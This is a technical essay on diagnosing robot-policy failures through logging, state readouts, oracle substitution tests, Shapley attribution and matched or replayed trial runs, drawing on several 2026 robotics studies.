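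The commitment record still does not explain a wrong choice. The robot may have mistaken one object for another or ignored the instruction.

### Predicted images

Some policies generate a short video of the expected future along with their commands. Li and colleagues tested one of these, Motus, and could identify the targeted object in 77 of 80 predicted videos. The robot later touched that object in all 77 cases, but in 46 of them it was the wrong object.

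Motus's forecasts were therefore excellent at predicting what the robot was about to touch, but they were a poor way to tell whether it was following the instruction. An investigator who checked only whether forecast and action agreed would have found no fault in any of the 77 runs. This result covers one policy on a small set of scenes. Reading the videos can also be difficult. *Same Goal, Different Words* found that vision-language models labeled them unreliably.

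Agreement also does not show that the forecast guides the commands, since both may follow from something earlier in the network. Li and colleagues replaced Motus's internal representation of the future with one from a run with a different instruction. The commands changed, but on average they shifted toward the other run's target by only 0.56 mm, which was within the margin of error. The team did not have the robot carry out the altered commands. Investigators can also mask random parts of the current camera image to find out which parts the commands depend on.

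### A state decoded from inside the network

A readout is a small formula that estimates a fact about the world, such as how far a drawer is open, from the activity inside a policy's network. Researchers fit the formula to examples without changing the network. An accurate readout is not enough reason to log its estimate as what the robot believed, even if that belief would explain a failure. For example, a belief that the drawer was already open would explain why the robot stopped pulling.

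In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates can be trusted. They fitted a readout to SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, using simulated runs of a robot opening a drawer. On new runs of the same kind, the estimate was off by 5.554 mm on average, which is small for a drawer that opens 160 mm.

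But the arm moves with the drawer, so a readout could predict the drawer's opening accurately from the arm's position alone. A formula that used only the time and the robot's joint positions predicted the opening to within 1.494 mm on runs of this kind.

To separate the two, Kim and colleagues placed the arm in four poses taken from a run. For each pose, they set the drawer 0, 40, 80, 120, 145 and 160 mm open, which gave 24 combinations for each of 12 starting scenes. They let the simulated objects settle and checked that the arm's pose stayed the same when only the drawer had moved.

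They then calculated the endpoint gain, which compares the change in the estimate with the real change between the two extreme positions:

gain = (estimate at fully open − estimate at closed) / (true opening at fully open − true opening at closed)

A gain of 1 means the estimate moved in the right direction by the right amount. A gain of 0 means the estimate was the same at both extremes, and a negative gain means it moved the wrong way. Kim and colleagues averaged the gain over the four arm poses in each scene and then over the scenes.

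The drawer's gain was 0.1806 (95% interval 0.1653 to 0.1978), so when the drawer went from closed to 160 mm open and the arm stayed still, the estimate moved by only about 29 mm. The average error over the combinations was 74.184 mm, compared with about 51 mm for guessing 100 mm every time.

The response was also weak with another network and on another task. With OpenVLA, the gain on the drawer was 0.15, and readouts for turning a faucet had gains of 0.02 and 0.05 with the two policies. General image networks that don't control robots showed a similar pattern. The policies may still contain some of the missing information. In a smaller test, a readout that used only SmolVLA's internal activity for the drawer's part of the image had a gain of 0.52.

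These pictures may also have been unfamiliar, because in ordinary runs the drawer is never fully open while the arm is still reaching for it. It is unclear from the study whether the weak response comes from the network, the readout's reliance on the arm, or the unfamiliar combinations of arm and drawer positions. In a failed run, the drawer and arm may stop moving together, so a readout that is accurate on ordinary runs may not be accurate on failed ones.

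The pattern did not reproduce for a free-standing mug. The mug's gain was also low, at 0.140, but the readout was off by 128 mm even in ordinary runs, so there was no accurate estimate to question. Kim and colleagues then prepared 64 more starting scenes to test the mug within the range of the training data. None passed both the physical checks and the check against the training data, so they did not calculate a gain.

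Another experiment shows how a readout could mislead an investigator. In seven failed runs with a different drawer, the drawer was still completely shut at the final measurement, but the readout indicated that it was between 97 and 125 mm open. The study does not establish that the policy uses anything like this estimate, so the readout doesn't show that the policy was treating the task as nearly finished, although it may have been. On a stove task, a readout barely responded to changes in the object's state, but the policy still succeeded in 60 of 64 runs.

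Decoded states can help flag runs that deserve a closer look, provided that the log labels them as estimates and records the readout's gain as well as its ordinary error. When Kim and colleagues added measures of the readout's response to a formula for predicting failures, the predictions improved modestly on 128 new starting scenes. The readout's average error on the same controlled images may work just as well as those measures.

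### Finished, and declared finished

The verdict row needs two entries because a robot can fail to detect correctly whether it has completed a task. It might put the cube in the bowl, carry on without detecting that the task is done, and knock the bowl over. It might also stop and report success with the cube still on the table.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, scored these separately for 20 AI models that acted as household agents in simulation. The agents chose actions such as moving forward or clicking on an object to use it, so the study does not cover low-level control of an arm. They saw only the view from their own camera, received no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each run with a report on the state of the task. The two scores are

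W = 1 if the goal condition holds in the final state, and 0 otherwise

B = 1 if W = 1, the last action is a report, and the report matches the final state, and 0 otherwise

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same average W, leaving the world in the right state in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs. Their average B was 37.1% for Doubao and 17.4% for InternVL. Most of that difference came from how InternVL ended the tasks, often running out of steps without reporting anything. If only B had been logged, InternVL would have seemed much worse at carrying out the tasks.

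The gap between W and B can also be small because a model reports success at every opportunity, which makes its report right whenever it has succeeded. The log should therefore count false reports as well. Chen, Fang and colleagues found that telling agents whether each action had worked helped most of them complete more tasks, but it improved the final reports only for models whose reports already reflected the state of the task.

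Because W depends on the final state, a run in which the robot fills the bowl and then tips it over scores the same as one in which the robot never lifts the cube. Recording when the goal condition first held would distinguish the two. The condition itself also needs checking, because in two of ManipScope's scenes the success rule accepted a run in which the robot had picked up a wrong object along with the right one.

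### How often to record

A detailed record of motion can still omit the decision that mattered. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of report in simulation. The policies were programs that called named skills for perception, grasping and movement. An AI coding agent wrote each program, received a report on how it had run, and revised it.

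The programs started with a 3% success rate. After revision, success on new scenes averaged 25% with reports that gave only the result of each run, 36% with reports on each motion, and 52% with reports on each skill, including what it returned and how the state had changed.

In the task of hanging a wrench on a hook, the robot missed at the end, and agents that saw only the result of the run kept changing the final reach. The error had occurred earlier, when the program incorrectly estimated the position of the ring on the wrench. The motion report omitted this step because it involved no motion, although the error caused a bad movement later. The success rate was 7% with reports on runs, 45% with reports on motions and 90% with reports on skills.

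More detailed reports were not always better. On a task of packing syringes into a container, reports on whole runs led to 90% success, compared with 55% for reports on motions and 50% for reports on skills. A syringe lying across the opening makes the problem obvious without more detail. Each program faced only ten new scenes per round, so smaller differences, such as 80% for motions and 70% for skills on a gear task, may be due to chance.

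The way the reports gave positions also affected success. With coordinates relative to the room, success over all tasks was 30%. Giving positions relative to the objects raised it to 40%, although the agents could have worked out the relative positions from the room coordinates. Marking functional parts, such as the wrench's ring, raised it to 52%. The readers were AI agents, and people may differ, but a person looking for a bad grasp would also rather see "ring 12 mm left of the fingers" than two sets of room coordinates.

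These results concern what to show the person or program diagnosing the failure, so they don't justify saving less data. Sensor readings should be frequent enough to capture brief events, such as a gripper opening early. A reading from a single moment can mislead, as Kim and colleagues found with their drawer readout. Its error averaged 72 mm over whole failed runs and 6 mm over whole successful ones, but at one early moment it was 3 mm in failures and 6 mm in successes.

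A VLA policy has no named skills to organize the log around, so the natural unit is one decision cycle. Each entry records the observation, the whole chunk of actions the policy issued, the part the robot carried out, and the state of the objects afterward. If the log also marks when the fingers touch, close on or release something, an investigator can start from a failure, such as a fallen cube, and work back to the last cycle in which nothing had gone wrong.

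## Replacing one part of the system at a time

Even when a good log narrows a failure down to one decision cycle, several parts of the robot may still be possible causes. In a substitution test, an investigator replaces one part with something that does its job correctly, keeps every other part the same, repeats the task and compares the results. The replacement may be an ideal component, often called an oracle, which uses information the robot lacks, such as the exact position of every object in a simulator. It may also be a recording, such as the commands from a successful run.

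For the dropped cube, the investigator could reset the scene and replay the commands recorded in a successful run. If the cube still falls, the gripper or its contact with the cube can cause a drop even when the commands are good. If the cube reaches the bowl every time, good commands are enough to prevent the drop, but this does not prove that a bad command caused it. The recorded motion may be slower, which can make up for a worn gripper.

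A substitution test needs a boundary where one part's output becomes another part's input, in a form that the investigator can replace. Most robots have one between the policy and the low-level controller. Some also have one between the policy and a planner, a program that divides the task into subtasks. A VLA policy usually has no such boundary between recognizing the bowl and deciding how to move, so the test has to treat the policy as one part.

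Substitution also works outside robotics, and a person can replace a component. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system that captioned photographs. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model composed sentences from those words, and a ranker chose the best sentence. Paid workers corrected one component's output, and the system continued from the corrected version. Correcting the detector improved the captions by 18%, the language model by 3% and the ranker by 27%. The system's designers had assumed that the detector would be the better component to improve.

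### Replaying good commands through the controller

Replaying recorded commands removes the policy from the test and leaves the controller and the body. A common type of controller sets the torque on each joint by the rule

torque = K_p × (c − m) − K_d × v

where c is the commanded angle, m the measured angle and v the joint's speed. K_p sets how strongly the motor corrects an error, and K_d sets how strongly it resists motion. If the joint turns at a steady speed and no other force acts on it, the torque must be zero, so

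c − m = K_d × v / K_p

The joint therefore trails its command whenever it moves. With K_p = 1,000, K_d = 100 and a speed of 0.3 radians per second, it trails by 0.03 radians. That is less than two degrees, but a hand half a meter from the joint lags by 15 mm.

*APEX* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed expert demonstrations of four simulated tasks through a controller with mismatched settings. The average tracking error was 30.84 milliradians, and only 62.5% of the replays succeeded. No policy was running, so bad policy choices cannot explain the failures.

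They then inserted APEX, a program that corrects each command before it reaches the controller. The correction depends on how far the joint is from its target and how the motion is changing, and APEX tunes its size during the run. The tracking error fell to 18.15 milliradians and success rose to 81.3%. Because the recordings were the same, the improvement must have come from execution. Execution might also explain the remaining failures, since APEX is not an ideal controller and more than half of the tracking error remained.

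Average error can obscure large errors at the moment that determines success. In one set of replays of a peg-insertion task, with joint friction set to zero, direct replay had an average error of 20.6 milliradians and succeeded 20% of the time. APEX had an average error of a little over 19 milliradians but succeeded 80% of the time. In the main replays of this task, APEX had reduced the error most around the moment of insertion, by up to 93%.

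These success rates depend on how badly the controller's settings matched the robot, so they do not show how often controllers cause failures in ordinary use. A recording also works only in the scene it came from. If the peg starts 2 cm to the left, even a perfect controller will carry out the recorded motion and miss the peg.

Zhao and colleagues also tested APEX with learned policies. This is a less strict substitution, because better execution changes what the policy observes next and therefore its later commands. With the VLA policy π0.5, APEX raised average success across 12 combinations of task and controller setting from 72.1% to 97.9%. Someone who knew only the lower figure might have started retraining the policy.

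When the policy is weak, better execution helps much less. On the peg task, three learned policies never succeeded under one mismatched controller, and with APEX they succeeded in 11%, 3% and 2% of runs. On a physical arm, the success rate rose in four of six combinations of policy and task and fell in the other two. Each of these rates comes from 20 trials, so one run changes the rate by 5 percentage points, and some of the differences may be due to chance. A controller that follows good commands more closely may also follow bad ones more closely.

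### Sending one plan through two dispatchers

An investigator can also record a planner's output and reuse it to test the later parts of the system. This is especially useful with language models, which may write a different plan each time. *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plans for a humanoid robot that handles objects and a four-legged robot that carries them. A dispatcher sends the steps of the plan to the robots. One version sends whatever the planner proposes. The other first checks, among other things, that the robot has the required skill, that the destination matches the user's request and that the carrier does not leave before it is loaded.

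In the main experiment, the planner wrote new plans for each version, and the version with checks could also send a faulty plan back for one revision, so differences in the results could come partly from the plans. To rule this out, the team had the planner write one plan for each scenario and ran the same plans through both dispatchers. Of the 35 steps, the dispatcher without checks sent out 9 that were invalid, while the one with checks sent out no invalid steps.

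The result follows partly from how the study defines an invalid step, because its criteria are largely the same ones the dispatcher checks. Refusing a step doesn't complete the task, and a step that passes every check can still end in a failed grasp. These tests used software stand-ins for the robots, and the physical robots made only two demonstration runs.

A separate simulation with a drone and a wheeled robot included eight scenarios with deliberate faults. The system without checks sent out all eight invalid steps, and six of them made a robot move. In the other two, the navigation software rejected the malformed destination, so an investigator who looked only at motion would have missed those bad dispatches.

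Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues also found that a planner with more information can make mistakes that are harder to catch. One request was to carry a red cube to a rooftop helipad, a place that did not exist in the system. Without a list of skills, the planner invented one, which is easy to detect. With the full list of skills and places, it sent the robot to a real location called "dropoff". A dispatcher that checked only whether names existed would have allowed this, so how well that check works depends on what information the planner is given.

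### How much is one part worth?

When a system has a planner and an executor, the investigator can replace either or both. "Executor" here means everything that carries out a subtask, which includes both the policy and the robot's body. Suppose that the four combinations have these success rates:

| | Learned executor | Ideal executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned planner** | 20% | 40% |
| **Ideal planner** | 30% | 100% |

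An ideal planner raises success by 10 points with the learned executor (from 20% to 30%) and by 60 points with the ideal executor (from 40% to 100%). An ideal executor raises success by 20 points with the learned planner and by 70 points with the ideal planner. The two parts interact, meaning that the benefit of improving one depends on how well the other works. This is common in robotics because a task usually needs both a sensible plan and a successful motion.

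Replacing both parts gains 80 points in total. A common way to divide such a gain is to average each part's value over the two possible orders of replacement:

planner: (10 + 60) / 2 = 35 points

executor: (20 + 70) / 2 = 45 points

This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Replacing only the planner gains 10 points and replacing only the executor gains 20, so 50 of the 80 points appear only when both are ideal. The rule gives each part half of those 50, but nothing about the robot makes an even split correct, and another rule could divide them differently. The shares therefore don't measure how much each part was to blame, even though they add up to 80.

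The shares also don't show why any single run failed. Suppose there are 100 starting scenes in which every combination gives a repeatable result and an ideal component never makes things worse. The table fits a case in which 20 scenes succeed without any improvement, 10 need only a better planner, 20 need only a better executor and 50 need both. It fits equally well if 20 succeed without any improvement, 10 need either one of the two improvements, 10 need only a better executor and 60 need both. To find out which improvements a particular failed run needed, the investigator has to try all four combinations on that run's starting scene. Bonin and colleagues did the equivalent with their simulated lock and found that nearly all the attempts that were both mistimed and too weak needed both repairs.

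An engineer who can improve only one part should look at the original table instead of the averages. With the current executor, even a perfect planner adds only 10 points, and a realistic one would probably add less.

Replacing a part with a better one can lower success. In an example from Nushi and colleagues, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model treated a teddy bear with glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person. A robot could have the same problem. If its policy had learned to aim slightly left because the arm always drifted right, it would miss once the drift was corrected. Nushi and colleagues therefore recommend testing fixes in combination as well as separately.

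A milder test replaces a part with a stronger version instead of an ideal one. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) did this with a simulated household agent, replacing the model in one module with a larger one and leaving the other modules unchanged. A larger model in either the planner or the executor brought only small improvements. The study suggests this shows a well-balanced design. But we would also expect small gains from separate upgrades if the two parts had to improve together, and only upgrading both could distinguish the two explanations.

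### Ideal plans and ideal execution in a household

*PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested all four combinations in a simulated home where the robot can operate appliances by pressing buttons or sending software commands. The learned planner was Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, and π0.5 moved the robot. The tests covered 40 runs, one for each task.

Success rates would have shown little here, because the learned systems had completed none of the 120 runs in the main evaluation. The study instead measured progress, the average share of the correct plan that the robot completed before the first subtask it failed to complete. When the planner could send software commands, the results were:

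| | π0.5 | Ideal executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned planner** | 9 to 10% | 34.1% |
| **Ideal plan** | 24.2% | 100% |

Using the ideal plan added about 15 points with π0.5 and 66 with the ideal executor. Both learned parts therefore limited the robot's performance, and the harm from poor planning was much more visible once the robot could carry out its subtasks.

The ideal planner issued the correct subtasks one at a time and read the simulator's state to tell when each was complete. If the robot undid an earlier step, the planner went back to it. It also sent the correct software commands to appliances. The 15 points therefore reflect better choices, perfect knowledge of progress, and some work that the arm would otherwise have had to do.

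That last contribution seems to have been the largest. When the robot had to press the buttons itself, progress was 6.3% with the ideal plan and 6.6% with the learned planner. Correct plans alone gave no measurable benefit because π0.5 couldn't carry them out. Pyo and colleagues attribute the gain with software commands mainly to the commands being correct.

The ideal executor was a set of scripts that carried out the physical subtasks the planner requested. If the planner named the wrong object or skipped a necessary step, the scripts either carried out the request as given or rejected it, but never corrected it. This kept the planner's mistakes visible. An executor that opened a door when the planner had left out that step would have made the planner look better than it was.

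Even so, this executor hid one of the planner's faults, its tendency to switch instructions too soon. In full runs without software commands, more than 80% of the learned planner's switches to a different instruction came after only five seconds. Without a planner, π0.5 and the other policy tested, GR00T N1.7, typically needed 22 to 24 seconds to pick up an object. With the ideal executor, the planner received its next observation only after the scripts had dealt with the current subtask, so it could not interrupt. The 34.1% therefore measures how well the planner chose subtasks when it could not switch too soon. With a slower executor, the early switching would return.

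The progress measure also misses some abilities because it stops at the first uncompleted subtask. A robot that never picks up the plate gets no credit for being able to start the dishwasher. Pyo and colleagues therefore also restored the simulator to moments in the training demonstrations when the robot was about to operate an appliance. From these starting points, access to software commands raised π0.5's success at operating appliances from 11.5% to 35.9%. In full runs, it raised success from 0.4% to 14.1%. The full-run rates were lower partly because earlier failures often kept the system from reaching the appliance step.

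### When the ideal executor causes new failures

An ideal component can remove the events that the investigator wants to study. In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026), the ideal executor changes objects' positions directly in the simulator, without simulating the grasp. This is useful for comparing planners under the same conditions, but it means that a cube can't slip during a grasp unless the benchmark introduces the failure. The benchmark can do this at chosen stages to test how a planner responds to a slip, though it can't measure how often a cube would slip from a real gripper.

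An ideal executor also needs its own instructions and controls, which can introduce errors. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) reports this problem in tests of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on the RoboMME benchmark. RoboMME has 16 simulated tasks that require a robot to remember what it has seen or done, with 50 test runs for each.

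In the main test, the model chose each position and orientation of the hand and whether to open or close the gripper. A motion-planning program then moved the arm there. The model succeeded in 737 of 800 runs, or 92.1%.

Jedlicki and colleagues labeled the 63 failures from the run records. In 25, the model declared the task finished too early. Of these, 23 came from a task in which the robot had to move a cube the way a video showed. When the video showed pushing, the benchmark required an open gripper at the end, and in all 23 failures the model's last gripper command was to close. Another 23 failures came from a task that required pressing a button to stop a moving cube on a target. In 12 of those, the fingers touched the button while the model was only moving the hand closer, and in 11 the press came too late. The remaining 15 included positions beyond the arm's reach and answers the software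 could not read.

In this second setting, the model chose a skill from a list and a point in the image. An ideal executor, a program with access to the simulator's state, then carried out the skill on the object nearest that point. The success rate was 77.8%, 14 percentage points lower than when the model controlled the arm itself, even though an ideal executor might be expected to prevent the accidental touches and the unreachable positions.

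That difference does not measure the effect of execution, because other things also changed. The model received a camera image every 1.5 seconds of simulated time instead of every 0.15 seconds, so it could miss brief events such as two containers swapping places. It also no longer had the robot's wrist camera. Jedlicki and colleagues say the two success rates are not directly comparable.

The executor's interface caused further failures. In one task, the instructions said that the gripper would reopen after a button press, but the ideal executor's skill left it closed. The model kept pressing the button, and only 14 of 50 runs succeeded. Adding a note that the gripper stays closed raised this to 50 of 50. In the moving-cube task, the skill for waiting stopped working 1.5 seconds before the cube had to stop, so when a model chose to wait longer, no time passed. In that task, 24 of 50 runs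 succeeded.

Supplying more frequent images on five tasks and correcting the note about the gripper raised overall success to 92.3%. A further correction to the moving-cube task raised it to 94.6%, but that correction revealed part of the answer because it included how long a press takes and when to press. To check whether the first two corrections also revealed answers, the researchers applied them to an older model, GPT-4o. On the 300 affected runs, GPT-6 Astra's successes rose from 173 to 289, while GPT-4o's rose only from 52 to 61, a change that chance could explain. This suggests that the corrections supplied information a capable model could use, rather than the solutions themselves.

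The corrected 92.3% is almost the same as the 92.1% from the main test, but execution may still matter, because differences on individual tasks largely cancel in the average. On the task of moving a cube as shown, the model succeeded in 86% of runs with the ideal executor and 54% when it controlled the arm. On the task of picking up the same cube again from a shuffled group, it succeeded in 78% of runs with the ideal executor, even with frequent images, and 100% when it controlled the arm. The cameras still differed between the two setups.

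To isolate the executor's effect, Jedlicki and colleagues propose testing each control method at each image rate, with the observations otherwise the same. They have not yet done this. Each setting had only one run per starting scene, and they made some of their choices after seeing results on the test scenes, so the exact success rates may be somewhat optimistic.

### Two planners under the same faults

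A substitution test can also show that a part is not needed to explain a failure. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) compared a language model, Llama 3, with a deterministic planner that read a block's true position from the simulator and always produced the same correct plan. Each planner controlled the same simulated arm in 75 runs of one task, picking up the block and placing it in a zone. The runs were paired, and both runs in a pair had the same starting positions and faults.

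Sixty of those pairs had no fault, outdated position readings, a slipping grip, both of these faults together, or a fault that shifted the arm's targets out of reach. Both planners succeeded in the same 33 pairs and failed in the other 27. The grip also slipped in the same runs for both. Using the better planner prevented none of the failures, so there is no reason to blame the language model's planning for them.

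The test gave the planners few opportunities to differ, so it does not establish that the language model plans as well as the deterministic program. Both succeeded in all 25 pairs with no fault or with outdated readings alone, because the outdated readings were off by only 2.5 cm, which the gripper could tolerate. Both failed in all 15 pairs with unreachable targets. In the remaining 20 pairs, a random draw fixed in advance determined whether the grip would slip, and neither system could pick up a dropped block and try again. A planner that could do so might have succeeded in some of those runs.

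Recording the block's final distance from the center of the zone, as well as success, shows that the plans were not equivalent. With the medium reach fault, both results count as failures, but the block ended up 22 cm from the center under the deterministic planner and 32 cm under the language model.

The sample is also small, with ten pairs without faults and only five for each type and level of fault. The five repetitions of each reach fault gave exactly the same placement error, so they add no information beyond a single run. Before the main experiment, Joy made 169 pilot attempts. Of these, 99 aborted before the simulated robot moved because of network errors, usage limits or other problems. Joy accepted the other 70 and kept all the pilot attempts separate from the 150 runs in the main comparison.

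In the other 15 pairs, a fault corrupted the planner's written output. The language model failed in all of them and the deterministic planner succeeded in all of them, which lowered the language model's overall success to 44%, compared with 64%. But the fault never affected the deterministic planner, because it passed its plan to the robot without writing it out as text. To compare the planners fairly, Joy would have had to convert the deterministic plan to text and corrupt it in the same way.

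## Matching two trials and checking that they match

A substitution test compares two runs, and its result is only as reliable as the match between them. Suppose an engineer tests rubber finger pads, and the cube starts 2 cm closer to the bowl in the padded run. If that run succeeds, the cause could be the pads or the shorter carry. The investigator has to decide what must be equal in the two runs, make it equal, and measure any remaining difference.

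### What has to be equal

| What to match | What it includes | How a mismatch could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Positions of objects and cameras, lighting | A cube nearer the bowl has less time to slip |
| Robot pose | Joint angles, finger opening | The hand may reach the cube from another side |
| Physics state | Speeds, contact forces, the controller's current target | A cube that was swinging hangs still after a reload |
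| Policy memory | Earlier images, commands still waiting in a chunk | One policy acts on a view that the other never received |
| Random streams | The random numbers that the policy and the simulator draw | A sensor error occurs in only one of the runs |
| Timing | Delay between image and command, time left before the limit | One robot has less time to recover from a miss |

A photograph can confirm that the scene and the robot's pose match, but not the rest of the state, such as the policy's memory. That memory is easy to overlook when a policy outputs commands in chunks. Suppose the investigator saves a run after the robot has carried out 12 of the 20 commands in a chunk. If the reloaded policy chooses new commands from a new image instead of finishing the remaining 8, it may correct an error that the original robot would have left uncorrected.

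Timing matters most on physical robots. A simulator can wait while the policy calculates, but a real hand keeps moving.

### Starting together or splitting partway

Two paired runs can differ from the beginning, or they can share a history and split at a chosen moment. Making the change at the beginning is simpler and suits changes that last the whole run, such as rubber pads on the gripper's fingers. This measures the total effect of the change, but the runs may diverge long before the moment of interest. For example, padded fingers may grip the cube at a different angle, so the two runs already differ in more than the pads by the time the arm swings toward the bowl.

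Splitting two trials partway through suits questions about one moment, such as whether a slower swing after a good grasp would have kept the robot from losing the cube. The answer applies only to runs that reach a good grasp.

In simulation, the investigator can split a run at a chosen moment by loading a saved state, or by resetting the simulator and replaying the commands up to that moment. Loading is faster, but the saved state may be incomplete. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) found that loading a saved state in the CALVIN robot simulator caused drifts of up to 1 cm. The simulator keeps information that its observations leave out, including the speeds of objects and the controller's target. The study therefore starts every run in a freshly started simulator and replays the commands from the beginning.

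### Matching by hand on a physical robot

Nobody can restore a physical robot and its surroundings exactly, but a careful procedure can make two trials match closely. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends one based on tests in which robot arms pushed a bowl, flipped a pancake and folded a shirt.

To reset the scene, the operator can lay the live camera image over a saved photograph of the starting layout and move the objects until the two line up. The operator can also use marks on the table. In the shirt tests, success depended heavily on the layout. Over five layouts, one policy succeeded in 72% of runs and another in 80%. Both always succeeded on three of the layouts and mostly failed on a fourth. If one policy had been tested mainly on easy layouts and the other mainly on hard ones, the first would have seemed far better.

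Repeating known layouts can also reveal an unintended change. After a lab reorganization, one of these policies failed all 8 runs on four layouts where it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20, including two layouts where it had never failed. The shirt started in the same places, so something else in the surroundings had probably changed. If an engineer had fitted a new gripper that week, they might well have blamed it for the failures.

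An overlay matches only what the camera shows. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend testing both policies in one session and switching between them, so that slow changes, such as a motor warming up, are spread over both. Strict alternation can still coincide with a regular pattern in the lab, which is one reason to choose the order at random.

They also recommend that the person who judges the runs not know which policy is running and not be the person who recorded the demonstrations, because someone who knows the robot well also knows how to arrange a scene so that it succeeds. The success criterion should be written down before the tests begin, since people can judge the same run differently. When three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down and tip it over, two called the run a failure and one called it a success.

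Blind judging is harder when the judge can see the intervention, such as rubber pads on the gripper. A second person could then score a photograph of the bowl that doesn't show the gripper.

### Equal snapshots, different continuations

A snapshot is a saved copy of a program's state at one moment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a run loaded from a snapshot may not continue as the original did. They tested 24 saved states from a benchmark for software agents in which tools fail at random, with failure rates of 5% and 20%. A fixed program that knew the correct steps continued each run in place of an AI model, so any difference between continuations had to come from the environment.

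Computers usually draw random numbers from a fixed sequence determined by a starting number called the seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp loaded each snapshot five times, using the same seed as the live run. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

The snapshot did not record how much of its random sequence the live run had already used, so the copies started the sequence from a different point and their tools failed at different moments. Setting the seed had barely helped. It left differences in 38% and 83% of states at the two failure rates, compared with the roughly 45% and 84% expected from unrelated random sequences. Once the snapshot also saved the position in the sequence and the copies resumed from it, all 24 continuations matched the live run at both failure rates.

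Two common checks would have missed the problem. The snapshots had identical hashes, which are short codes calculated from the saved data. The researchers' hash check detected all 45 changes they made to single items in a snapshot, but a hash can't detect that something was never saved. Comparing the copies with one another would also have missed the problem, because they all had the same fault. The investigator has to compare a copy with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the start by replaying its commands.

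Checking only the final result would also have missed it, because the final grades never differed under any condition. The fixed program tried again when a tool failed, so the experiment shows that the continuations differed, but not that such differences would change what a learned policy does. In a robot simulator, a random sensor error arriving one step later might have no effect, or might make the hand miss the cube.

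### Exact replay and equal distributions

Exact replay means that a restored run continues bit for bit as the original did. Equality of distributions is a weaker requirement, under which each possible result must be equally likely whether the run continues from the restored state or the original one.

To see which claims need which, write Y(x, a, u) for the outcome of a run. Here x is the state at the split, a is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it, and u stands for all the random events that follow. A claim about one particular run concerns

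Y(x, 1, u) − Y(x, 0, u)

with the same u in both terms. "This cube would have reached the bowl if the fingers had stayed closed" is such a claim, and testing it directly takes exact replay. A claim about success rates concerns averages over the random events:

E[Y(x, 1, U)] − E[Y(x, 0, U)]

Equal distributions are enough to test a claim such as "From this state, keeping the fingers closed raises success from 20% to 70%." But the investigator needs many continuations with and without the intervention, because a single success may be due to chance.

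Even if two runs start at the right point in the random sequence, they can use different random numbers after the intervention. If a slower swing lasts long enough for the policy to calculate one more chunk, that calculation may draw extra random numbers and shift all the later ones. Pakdamansavoji reduced this problem by setting a separate seed for each of the policy's calculations.

Exact replay may be unavailable in software too, for example with an AI model that a company runs on its own servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose measuring and reporting how often restored runs agree with live runs. For claims about averages, they propose deciding in advance how large a difference between restored and live runs is acceptable.

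### How close a replay should be

*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets numerical limits for an acceptable replay. The team collected 2,000 simulated scenarios in which a robot had gone off course, for example by losing its grasp. To recreate one, the simulator resets the scene and replays the recorded commands up to that point. The team checked three replays of each candidate scenario. The hand and the objects had to be within 2 mm of their original positions, and the last five camera images had to average above 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The team removed candidates that failed from the benchmark.

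As with tracking error, whether 2 mm matters depends on the task. Positions and images don't show how hard the fingers are pressing. Removing the states that fail the check may also leave the benchmark with too few precarious grasps, such as a cube hanging by one edge, because the states most sensitive to small errors are the most likely to fail.

RoboRecover matches the state of the world at the split but not the policy's memory, because each policy starts from there with an empty history. The tests therefore show what a policy can do from a given state, not what it would have done if it had reached that state itself. One policy, UnifoLM, succeeded in 98.83% of ordinary runs and 48.00% of runs from these states. If a policy relies on past images, the missing history could cause part of such a drop.

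### Two runs, then three

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used matched runs to test how 14 policies respond when the world changes partway through a task. Each of its 8,000 simulated cases pairs an undisturbed run with a second run that starts from the same state with the same seed. In the second run, the simulator replays the same commands until the hand comes near the object. Then the simulator changes one thing, such as moving the target or shifting the camera, and the policy takes over.

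Every policy succeeded less often after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moving the target reduced success the most for 11 of the 14 policies. SmolVLA had the smallest average drop, but it succeeded in only 26.1% of undisturbed runs, and the paired runs show that the change turned 56.1% of those successes into failures.

A pair of this kind mixes two effects. The changed scene may simply be harder. A change in mid-motion may also catch the robot with commands that suit the old scene, although by then it has already covered part of the distance. Separating these effects requires another run in which the change is present from the start. Zhang and colleagues added one for camera shifts, with 1,000 cases for each of three policies:

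| Policy | Camera unchanged | Camera moved before the start | Camera moved midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better when the camera moved midway than when it moved before the start, so starting with the familiar view helped. In 106 cases, X-VLA succeeded when the camera stayed in place or moved midway but failed when it moved before the start. In 74 of those failures, the hand never came within 18 cm of the object.

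However, moving the camera before the start changes the entire run. By the time the hand nears the object, the robot may have taken a different route from the one it takes when the camera moves midway. CALVIN-MAX removes this difference by using chains of five instructions and changing something during only one of them. Three runs share every command until that instruction begins. In the unchanged run, nothing happens. In the early-change run, the change is in place as the instruction begins. In the late-change run, the same change arrives while the robot is moving. Their success rates are related by

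late − unchanged = (early − unchanged) + (late − early)

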